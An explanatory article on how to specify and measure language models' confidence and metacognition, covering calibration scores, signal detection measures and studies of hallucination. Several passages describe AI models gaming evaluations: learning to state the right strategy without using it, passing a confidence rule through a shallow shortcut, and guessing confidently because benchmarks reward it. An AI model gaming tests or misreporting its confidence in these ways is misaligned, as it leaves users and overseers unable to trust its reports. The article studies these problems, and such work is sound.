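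A machine can also have sensitivity without calibration. Suppose it gives 99% confidence for each of its 80 right answers and 97% for each of its 20 wrong ones. A doctor who knew to trust only answers above 98% could separate right from wrong perfectly, but one who took the percentages literally would trust all 20 mistakes. The machine that marked 25 answers as doubtful, seven of which were right, could be both sensitive and calibrated if it gave 28% for those answers and 97% for the rest. Researchers have several formulas for scoring sensitivity and calibration.

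Suppose a machine's confidence comes from a record of how often medical students get each question right. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so this confidence might be fairly well calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. But the machine would also be confident about a question that students find easy, even if it concerned a drug missing from the machine's training data. Testers could look for this problem by comparing two machines that make different mistakes. If the first machine's confidence predicts the second machine's mistakes as well as it predicts the first machine's own, that confidence probably reflects only the difficulty of the questions.

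An engineer could make a machine's confidence refer to the machine itself by recording its results and giving it a table of them. The table might show that the machine is right 95% of the time in cardiology and 60% in dermatology. But if an update damaged its knowledge of cardiology, the table would still give 95%, because that figure doesn't depend on the machine's present state.

Testing for the right cause by asking questions is difficult. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 200 questions that test whether a model can tell which conditions in a problem were relevant to its reasoning. If a model solves the problem but picks the wrong conditions, it probably didn't keep track of how it got there. A model that picks the right ones may have kept track, or it may have reread the problem and worked out which conditions matter.

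A confidence report can also have the right cause and still be a poor indicator of whether the answer is correct. The model that is certain about Sydney may be describing its internal state accurately. Liu and colleagues call agreement between expressed and internal confidence "faithful calibration", and point out that it does not guarantee accuracy.

Burnell and colleagues' approach does not require a machine's reports to have the right cause. Someone might not need this requirement either if their machine never changes and they use it on cases much like those in its record. The cause matters more if the machine learns or its developers keep updating it. The evidence is mixed on whether current language models' reports have this kind of cause.

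A machine could meet the first four requirements and still ignore its own confidence when it acts. It might correctly give a 40% chance that a prescription is right, then send it to the pharmacy anyway. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon makes this objection to tests that only ask a model for a confidence figure. zxsimon, whose prize-winning entry was a different test, suggests betting games, in which a model's choices reveal how confident it is.

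Jon-Paul Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) includes 72 questions that work in a similar way. Before answering, the model chooses one of three options:

- It can answer directly, for full credit if it is right and none if it is wrong.
- It can ask for a hint and compete for half credit.
- It can decline to answer and take a quarter of the credit.

If the hint guarantees a right answer, then to get the highest expected score, a model should answer directly when it has more than a 50% chance of being right and ask for the hint otherwise. If the hint doesn't guarantee a right answer, the model should decline only when its chance of being right is below 25% without the hint and below 50% with it.

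These choices reveal a model's confidence only if the model is trying to maximise its expected score. A cautious model might ask for hints it doesn't need, and so look less confident than it is. Acting on confidence also doesn't help if the confidence is unrelated to whether the model is right. A machine that consulted a specialist whenever a random number came out below 50 would meet the fifth requirement if the number counted as its confidence, but it would be choosing which patients to ask about at random.

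Finally, a machine might meet the first five requirements in medicine but give 95% confidence to answers about tax law that are right only half the time. Private test questions that were all medical wouldn't reveal this. Liu and colleagues describe early evidence that the quality of language models' self-assessment varies between subjects, and warn that this could make them risky to deploy. A developer could have the machine decline every question outside medicine. This would prevent overconfidence about tax law, but the machine would fail to separate the tax questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

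With these distinctions, one can write a requirement that a machine could clearly fail, such as "On new cases from each of the hospital's departments, at least 90% of the machine's mistakes must be among the 25% of answers it marks as most doubtful, and it must send all of those answers to a doctor." The machine that caught 18 of its 20 mistakes would barely pass the first half. This rule covers sensitivity, action and a limited range of domains. It doesn't cover what causes the machine's doubts, so a hospital that cared about the cause would need another rule.

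### Confidence about confidence

The requirements so far treat confidence as a single number, but two beliefs with the same number can differ in how firm they are. Suppose a machine gives each of two coins a 50% chance of landing heads. It knows nothing about the first coin's bias and treats every possible bias as equally likely, but it has good evidence that the second coin is close to fair.

The difference shows when the machine sees each coin tossed once. Statisticians often describe a belief about a coin's bias with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), under which the probability of heads is a/(a + b). Each head the machine sees adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b.

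| | First coin | Second coin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(100, 100) |
| Estimate for heads | 1/2 = 50% | 100/200 = 50% |
| Estimate after one head | 2/3 = 67% | 101/201 = 50.2% |
| Estimate after ten heads in a row | 11/12 = 92% | 110/210 = 52% |

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which all biases of the coin are equally likely. Beta(100, 100) is roughly what someone would believe after seeing the coin land heads 100 times and tails 100 times.

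Knowing how firm an estimate is helps a machine decide whether to look for more information. Suppose it will win $1 if it guesses the next toss correctly, and can pay to watch one toss first. With the first coin, watching raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67%, so watching is worth about 17 cents. With the second coin, watching is worth about a quarter of a cent. Similarly, a diagnosis that is 50% likely before any blood tests calls for a different next step from one that is 50% likely after all of them.

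Researchers call the part of uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge "epistemic", and the part that comes from chance "aleatoric". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further information would allow a better prediction than 50%.

It is hard to reward a machine for reporting this firmness truthfully. For ordinary probabilities, developers can train a model with scoring rules under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, proved a result suggesting that no such rule exists for reports of epistemic uncertainty. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves a similar result for forecasters who report a range, such as a 60% to 80% chance of rain.

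The coins show why this is difficult. Suppose a tester asks the machine for its whole Beta distribution and scores the report against a single toss. Whether the machine believes Beta(1, 1) or Beta(100, 100), it gives heads a 50% probability, so a given report has the same expected score under both beliefs. If reporting Beta(1, 1) is the best choice for a machine that believes it, it is also the best choice for one that believes Beta(100, 100).

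With coins, a tester can tell the two beliefs apart by asking about two tosses of the same coin. The chance of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3, or 33%, under the first belief, and about 25% under the second. It is less clear how to do this for a medical question that has one answer and comes up once. A tester could instead give the machine new evidence and measure how much its confidence changes.

People have some ability to judge how good their own confidence judgements are. Liu and colleagues reported in July 2026 that nobody had yet studied whether language models can do this.

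### Problems without an answer key

Calibration can be tested only when we know which answers were right. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money. She draws on her life experience to explain why they should compromise now and put their relationship first in the long run. It is hard to say what being "80% confident" in this advice would mean, since money and family ties share no common scale. Even if the children follow the advice, nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise.

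Some tests of confidence can separate how well a subject does a task from how well the subject judges its own performance. But Johnson and colleagues find them too narrow, because the tasks are well defined and often confined to the laboratory. They think a test of wisdom should describe a situation in realistic detail and assess the reasoning as well as the decision.

One existing way to test complicated abilities is to reuse tasks from psychology experiments. These tasks are probably in language models' training data, so testers would have to rewrite them with new details. They also tend to provide little context and measure only outcomes. Another way is to have experts judge the quality of a model's output. This suits reasoning better, but testers have to convert the experts' opinions into numbers to compare models.

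Johnson and colleagues start their proposal from tests of wise reasoning in people. In these tests, a person reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that are hard to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Raters then score the reflection against criteria they fixed in advance. The researchers would give machines new and more detailed dilemmas, including some that a machine might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human raters could score the answers, and so could other models if their scores agreed with each other.

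If one criterion is recognising the limits of one's knowledge, a model could still score well by opening every answer with a paragraph about how little an outsider can know about a family. Raters might all reward that paragraph, so their agreement wouldn't show that the model had thought about the particular family it was asked about.

Testers could partly deal with this by changing the facts of a dilemma. Johnson and colleagues note that Willa would question her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. A tester could present the dilemma with and without that detail and check whether the model's advice changes. This would catch a model that gives stock advice. However, the tester would have to decide in advance which details should matter, and experts may disagree.

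Johnson and colleagues think there is a limit to what any test can establish before people use a machine in the real world, so they recommend introducing such machines slowly.

### When the test becomes the training target

Once developers have a test, they can train a machine to pass it. Johnson and colleagues point out that training usually rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them, so an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The resulting system could often make the same decisions as a wise person but lack the metacognition that makes the person wise. As one remedy, they suggest asking the model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. This would rule out some lucky answers, but the reported strategy is also an output, so the model could learn to name the right strategy without using it.

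Specifying confidence raises the same problem. Suppose a company trains a medical machine to meet a hospital's rule that at least 90% of its mistakes must be among the answers it marks as doubtful. The machine might learn to detect when its own knowledge is weak. It might instead learn to mark every answer to a question that mentions a rare disease as doubtful. If at least 90% of its mistakes are on those questions, the second method would pass too.

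Suppose one machine has learned to detect its own weak spots, and another has only learned to mark its answers about rare diseases as doubtful. The two would behave differently after an update that taught them a lot about rare diseases but damaged their knowledge of common ones. The first could change which answers it marked, while the second would still mark the rare diseases and miss its new mistakes. Testing them on fresh questions of the same kind before the update wouldn't reveal the difference, because the second machine has learned a pattern and not a list of answers.

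To find out which method the machine uses, testers could teach it one new fact, then check whether its confidence rises on questions that depend on that fact and stays the same on others. This test would also become less informative if developers trained on it, so a specification may need to name some tests that developers are not allowed to use in training.

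## How can confidence be scored against performance?

Testers usually score a machine's confidence by asking it questions with known answers, collecting a confidence figure for each answer, and comparing those figures with whether each answer was right. The comparison can measure both calibration and sensitivity, but the result also depends on how the testers obtained the confidence figures and how hard the questions were.

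### Getting a confidence figure

The simplest method is to ask the machine to state its confidence as a number, either before or after it answers. Asking before shows whether the machine expects to be able to answer. Asking afterwards produces a judgement about one particular answer, which the machine can reread. Rereading may expose a mistake, but it may also bias the machine towards what it has just written.

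The scale on which a model reports its confidence also matters. Dai's *Rescaling confidence* (2026) studied how the scale's design affects the confidence that language models report. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

A tester can instead use the probabilities that a language model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Cacioli averages their logarithms:

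confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(tᵢ) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Without the averaging, long answers would look doubtful just because they are long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average logarithm is −0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities also partly measure fluency, as Cacioli points out, so a correct answer in unusual wording may score low.

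The third method, counting how often repeated answers agree, works with any model, but asking ten times takes ten times the computation. The result also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At the lowest temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement is close to 100% even when the answer is wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* warns that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. A score therefore applies to both a model and the method used to get its confidence, and the same model might score well with one method and badly with another.

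### Scoring two models

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence on every question. Model B gives 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It gives 40% confidence on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

The most common score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

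ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |success rate in g − average confidence in g|

N is the total number of answers and n_g is the number in group g. Model A has one group, where confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its error is 0. Model B's error is also 0, because its success rates of 90% and 40% match its confidence in each group. Grouping can also hide errors. If a tester puts answers with 90% and 50% confidence in the same group, overconfidence in some can cancel out underconfidence in others.

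The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Model A's confidence is 0.3 away from the outcome on 70 answers and 0.7 away on 30, so it scores (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49)/100 = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.15 for Model B.

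Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, and is 0.21 for both models. C is a squared version of calibration error and is 0 for both. R is resolution, which measures how far the success rates of the confidence groups spread around the overall success rate. Model A has a resolution of 0 because it has only one group. Model B's is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06, which accounts for the whole difference between the models.

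The third common score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence figures. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to being right, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Model B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and another 708 are ties, which count as half. So Model B scores (1,296 + 354)/2,100 = 0.79. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so it scores 0.50.

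This number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, usually called AUROC. To draw the curve, the tester takes every confidence threshold and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B with its figures halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
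| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last column shows what would happen if Model B gave 45% and 20% instead of 90% and 40%. Its answers would be just as well sorted, but it would be badly underconfident, and its Brier score would be worse than Model A's. A developer could fix this by doubling every figure, but no such adjustment would help Model A, because it gives every answer the same figure.

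A user may care more about a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. If Model B answers only the 60 questions on which it is 90% confident, its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. Model A has no basis for choosing which questions to skip, so its accuracy stays at about 70%.

### Easy questions and habits of confidence

These scores partly reflect how easy the questions are. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and outputs 95% confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.05, far better than Model B's 0.15, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The low score comes entirely from O, which shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%.

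A general tendency to be confident can distort results too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, asked it to say yes or no to whether it knew the answer. Because the conversations were separate, the model couldn't base its "yes" on an answer it had just given. The simplest way to score the replies is to count how often "yes" goes with a right answer and "no" with a wrong one.

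By this count, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best of three commercial models, with 90.7% agreement. But it answered 92.7% of the factual questions correctly, so it would have reached 92.7% agreement by saying "yes" every time, and 96% of its replies were in fact "yes". On very hard questions, a model could score highly by always saying "no".

People have such habits too. Fleming and Lau describe someone who does moderately well on a task but is too modest to report high confidence in anything. The correlation between that person's confidence and accuracy would be low even if they could privately tell which answers were right.

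### Comparing a machine with an ideal observer

Signal detection theory can separate ability from habit, and it applies most naturally to a choice between two options. Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a fracture. It labels 420 of the 500 fractured bones as fractured, a hit rate of 84%, and also labels 80 of the 500 healthy bones as fractured, a false-alarm rate of 16%.

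The theory assumes that each X-ray produces some amount of evidence for a fracture inside the machine. The evidence varies, following one bell curve for healthy bones and another, higher up the scale, for fractures. The machine says "fracture" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. If the two curves have the same width, the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

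where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of its area to the left. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, this machine has a d′ of about 2. The formula for the cutoff is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which gives 0, the midpoint between the curves. If the machine became readier to say "fracture", both rates would rise but d′ would stay the same.

Now suppose that the machine also marks each answer as high or low confidence. An ideal observer would use the same evidence for this as for its answer, and would be more confident the further the evidence was from the cutoff. If its cutoff is at the midpoint and it reports high confidence whenever the evidence is at least k away, then

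share of right answers with high confidence = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

share of wrong answers with high confidence = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the area of a standard bell curve to the left of x. The bottom of each fraction is the chance of being right or wrong, and the top is the chance of being right or wrong with high confidence.

These formulas show what is wrong with some simpler remedies. Park and colleagues apply the formula for d′ directly to confidence, counting "yes" on a question the model gets right as a hit and "yes" on a question it gets wrong as a false alarm. Gemini's hit rate works out at about 97% and its false alarm rate at about 88%, which gives a d′ of 0.68, the lowest of the three commercial models. This method exposes a habit of saying "yes", but it doesn't completely remove the habit's effect on the score. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 scores 1.12 by this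 method if it uses k = 0.5, and 1.50 if it uses k = 2 and so reports high confidence less often. Fleming and Lau explain that the formula assumes bell curves of equal width, and the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't follow such curves even when the evidence for fractures and healthy bones does. Park and colleagues also calculate the area under the curve as a check.

The area under the curve doesn't need that assumption, but it still depends on how easy the task is. An ideal observer scores about 0.66 when its d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when its d′ is 2, even though it makes full use of its evidence both times. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three language models on three tasks each and found that the area under the curve rose with d′ (rank correlation 0.9).

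*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed a measure called meta-d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

Suppose the X-ray machine reports high confidence in 607 of its 840 right answers (72%) and 82 of its 160 wrong ones (51%). An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 that was confident in 72% of its right answers would be confident in only 27% of its wrong ones, so the machine falls short of that standard. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 and k = 0.5 would produce the machine's 72% and 51%, so the machine's meta-d′ is 1. With more than two levels of confidence, usually no value fits perfectly, so a computer finds the value that makes the observed ratings most probable.

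Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a ratio that Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. The X-ray machine's is 1/2 = 0.5. The usual reading is as follows:

- **A ratio of 1** means that confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the answers.
- **A ratio below 1** means that some of this evidence does not reach the confidence ratings.
- **A ratio above 1** means that confidence draws on something that the answers did not. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* gives the example of a first judgement made under time pressure. A language model that answered at once and then worked through the problem before rating its answer might also have a ratio above 1.

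The choice between meta-d′ and the ratio meta-d′/d′ depends on what the score is for. Suppose two machines both have a meta-d′ of 1, but one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, use a similar pair to point out that both are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the one with the lower d′ is closer to ideal for its d′. A doctor deciding which answers to check would care about meta-d′. The ratio would be more useful to a developer who wanted to know whether the confidence could improve without the answers improving.

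Maniscalco and Lau also simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 whose evidence became noisier between the answer and the confidence rating. Over ten million trials, its meta-d′ was 1.07. They add that many other faults could also lower meta-d′, so the measure is "descriptive but not explanatory".

### Problems with the ratio

Researchers long assumed that task difficulty did not affect the ratio. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested this and other properties of 17 measures, using six large datasets of people making two-choice judgements about images. To check whether the measures responded to self-knowledge, Rahnev picked a few answers at random, then lowered the confidence ratings of the right ones and raised those of the wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should.

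Measures that don't adjust for performance, including meta-d′ and the area under the curve, were on average 1.3 to 3 standard deviations higher on easy tasks. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ slightly overcorrected for this, and was 0.18 standard deviations lower on easy tasks. The difference, meta-d′ minus d′, overcorrected more, by 0.58 standard deviations. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had also found that the ratio depends on performance, though much less than the difference does. When Rahnev shifted people's ratings towards the top of the scale, their ratios rose by about 0.27 standard deviations, so a general tendency to report high confidence still affects the ratio somewhat.

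The ratio is also unstable on very hard tasks, because it is divided by a d′ close to zero. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy when there are two options. Even then, the correlation between people's ratios on different days was only 0.42 with 400 answers a day, and 0.16 with 50. This should be less of a problem for a language model that its developers leave unchanged, since it doesn't get tired and can answer thousands of questions. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 for each estimate.

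Another problem, Rahnev warns, is that mixing questions of different difficulty can inflate the ratio. If some X-rays are clear and others blurred, a machine can improve its ratings just by being less confident about the blurred ones. This problem may be worse for language models than for people, because developers usually test them on a mix of easy and hard questions. A high ratio on such a test might reflect knowledge of which questions are hard in general, and a ratio of 1 would not show that the model had used all of its evidence.

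Rahnev nevertheless found no measure that was clearly better, and recommends the ratio as a default alongside at least one other measure.

### Using the ratio with language models

The ratio assumes a choice between two options, so researchers have looked for ways to give language models such a choice. Servajean and Servajean chose tasks that already had two options, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, or whether someone had removed the word "the" from it. The model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

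The ratio and the area under the curve sometimes ranked models in opposite orders. Mistral's model had a higher ratio but a smaller area when telling spoken sentences from written ones than DeepSeek's model had when telling positive sentences from negative ones. Mistral's d′ was lower, which would explain why the two measures disagreed. Someone comparing only the areas would have concluded that DeepSeek's model had better self-knowledge.

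Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a score for multiple-choice questions in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, it turns each question into a choice between two options, obtains the model's confidence, estimates the model's ability at the task (d̂) and the ability implied by its confidence (d\*), and divides the second by the first. The resulting score, d\*/d̂, is closely related to meta-d′/d′. Wang and colleagues tested it on eight sets of questions and found that the way they obtained confidence affected the score. They also found that models with better overall performance had better metacognition, which could be a real connection or could mean that the division had not completely removed the effect of performance.

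Park and colleagues' measure is different, although Liu and colleagues' survey describes it as an estimate of meta-d′. It applies the ordinary d′ formula to "yes" and "no" replies, without working out what an ideal observer would have done, so it makes no allowance for how well the model answers the factual questions. For the curve they need finer gradations than "yes" and "no", so they use the probabilities of those two tokens:

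confidence = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.75, even though it would usually just say "Yes".

Signal detection theory can also help measure whether uncertainty affects what a model does. Servajean and Servajean told models that one of the two possible mistakes was especially risky, and measured how far the cutoff c moved. If the X-ray machine responded to such a warning by changing half of its "fracture" answers to "healthy" at random, its d′ would fall from 2 to about 1.2. If it raised its cutoff instead, it would change only the "fracture" answers with the least evidence behind them, and its d′ would stay at 2. So a model whose cutoff moves while its d′ stays the same is probably changing its least certain answers. The models usually moved their cutoffs in the right direction, and d′ clearly changed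 in only four of 27 comparisons.

### Confidence as information

Some researchers prefer to measure how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. This doesn't require two options or bell curves. Cacioli uses a version of a measure that Peter Dayan introduced in 2023:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the results, which measures how uncertain someone would be about whether an answer was right if they knew only the overall success rate. I(correct; confidence) is how much learning the confidence reduces that uncertainty.

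A success rate of 70% gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Once Model B's confidence is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits when its confidence is 90% and 0.97 bits when it is 40%, a weighted average of 0.67 bits. Its confidence therefore removes 0.21 of the 0.88 bits, which gives a score of 0.24. Model A's confidence removes no uncertainty, so it scores 0.

When there are few answers, even random confidence figures will seem to contain some information, because some will match the results by chance. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the figures among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the average score of the shuffled figures.

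The measure also fails to detect reversed confidence. If Model B swapped its two figures, giving 40% where it now gives 90%, its score would still be 0.24, because the figures would be just as informative to someone who knew about the swap. The area under the curve would drop to 0.21. The measure adjusts for the success rate but not for how much evidence the model had, so an ideal observer would score about 0.06 with a d′ of 1 and 0.19 with a d′ of 2. The measure is easier to apply than the ratio but separates self-knowledge from skill less well. In Cacioli's own experiments, it ranked four language models in the same order as the area under the curve did.

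### Answers in the model's own words

People mostly ask language models open questions, which don't suit the meta-d′/d′ ratio. Calculating d′ requires hits and false alarms, and there are none when a model names a city instead of choosing between two options. Servajean and Servajean accept that a tester can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but warn that this may violate the method's assumptions. Cacioli thinks it defeats the purpose, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio ends up near 1 for any model.

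Open answers are also harder to mark. Cacioli first used a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. Human checks showed that it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it missed right answers inside longer sentences. Correcting this raised the measured accuracy of Mistral's model from 43% to 56%, and moved it from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. Cacioli withdrew an earlier claim that the less accurate models had more informative confidence. About 18% of the answers that the improved program still rejects are right.

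Such errors are especially harmful when they depend on style. If a model's confident, correct answers look wrong because its sentences are long, the model will seem to lack self-knowledge.

### Where the confidence comes from

Fleming and Lau note that every measure of metacognitive sensitivity is calculated from the same table, which records how often each level of confidence accompanied right and wrong answers. Two machines with identical tables therefore get identical scores, even if one bases its confidence on its own internal state and the other on a record of how medical students performed.

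Cacioli and both Servajeans accept this limit and claim only that confidence predicts success. To find out more, a tester has to change something about the machine or the task. Park and colleagues taught models invented facts, then tested whether the models could tell which of those facts they knew. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned from its original training how hard the questions were. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tests whether models act on their confidence instead of asking them to report it.

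A low score can also mislead. Fleming and Lau describe a person who vividly hallucinates a target and reports seeing it with high confidence. The tester records a confident mistake, which lowers the person's sensitivity score, but the person may have described their own experience accurately. Similarly, the language model that gives a wrong answer about Sydney with high confidence may be reporting its internal state accurately.

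## How well do language models know what they know?

Some of the studies in Liu and colleagues' survey credit language models with something like metacognition, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own answers well. The question is difficult partly because a model can fail in several ways. It may have no internal signal that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, it may have a signal that doesn't affect the confidence it reports, or it may express doubt and then answer anyway. Most of the models researchers have examined had a useful signal, but getting them to report it and act on it has been harder.

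### Predicting success before answering

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early set of experiments from the AI company Anthropic. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most were pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered and the model could see all of them. Replacing one option with "none of the above" clearly worsened both accuracy and calibration. The models could also judge their own answers. The researchers had a model propose an answer, showed it that answer alongside several others it had generated, and measured the probability it assigned to the proposed answer being "true". Answers that scored above 50% were right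 much more often than the model's answers in general. These probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt included examples of the task.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict whether it would get a question right before answering it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the label. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.86, where 0.5 would be chance.

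This ability transferred only partly to other tasks. The table shows the area under the curve for the largest model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
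| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred less well than sensitivity. After training on trivia, the model was good at separating arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.19. The score fell to 0.04 when the training included arithmetic. On the missing-word task, the model gave low probabilities to almost everything.

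Some of the transfer results were more encouraging. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had never included such articles. Hints for mathematical problems also raised the model's confidence, while hints from unrelated problems lowered it and wrong hints partly misled the model.

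Kadavath and colleagues recognised that their model might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, they trained two models of the same design on different text and compared their confidence on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's confidence averaged 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only Model B could answer. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on Model A's. Each model's confidence therefore partly reflected what that particular model knew, but the difference was only about six percentage points. The rest of what the models had learned was probably about how hard the questions are in general.

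### Why models guess

These results came from models trained only to imitate text. An assistant built on such a model often gives confident false answers instead of admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

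Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, and holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can sort them: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is tied to its rate of mistakes on this sorting test:

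error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements / errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. δ is the gap between how often the model generates statements it gives a high probability and how often those statements occur in the training text. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if a model can't tell true statements from false ones in some area, it will also generate false ones there.

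Birthdays are hard for language models because no pattern connects them to people's names. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This prediction uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about 20% of future sightings will be of new species. Similarly, the facts that appear only once in the training text give an estimate of how many facts are missing from it.

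A model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know" every time, but it would then have a large δ, because its training text doesn't look like that. Kalai and colleagues therefore think hallucination is a natural result of pretraining but not an inevitable feature of the finished assistant.

The second part of their explanation covers why later training doesn't remove the problem. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine of them marked every response as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and the second guesses, the first scores 60, while the second scores about 70 and gives about 30 false answers. Developers who choose models by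 these scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 50%, the deduction is one point per mistake, so the guesser would score 40 and the other model would still score 60.

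The mathematical part of this account holds under its assumptions. The part about benchmarks is an argument from incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rules to see whether it guessed less. But some evidence fits the argument. Plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that score well. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their own assistants. A simple temperature adjustment mostly repaired it, so training had distorted those models' confidence figures without destroying the information in them.

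### Accuracy and consistency

Kadavath and colleagues' experiments did not show what a trained model bases its confidence on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), using ten open-weight models. Before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, the models estimated their chance of getting each one right.

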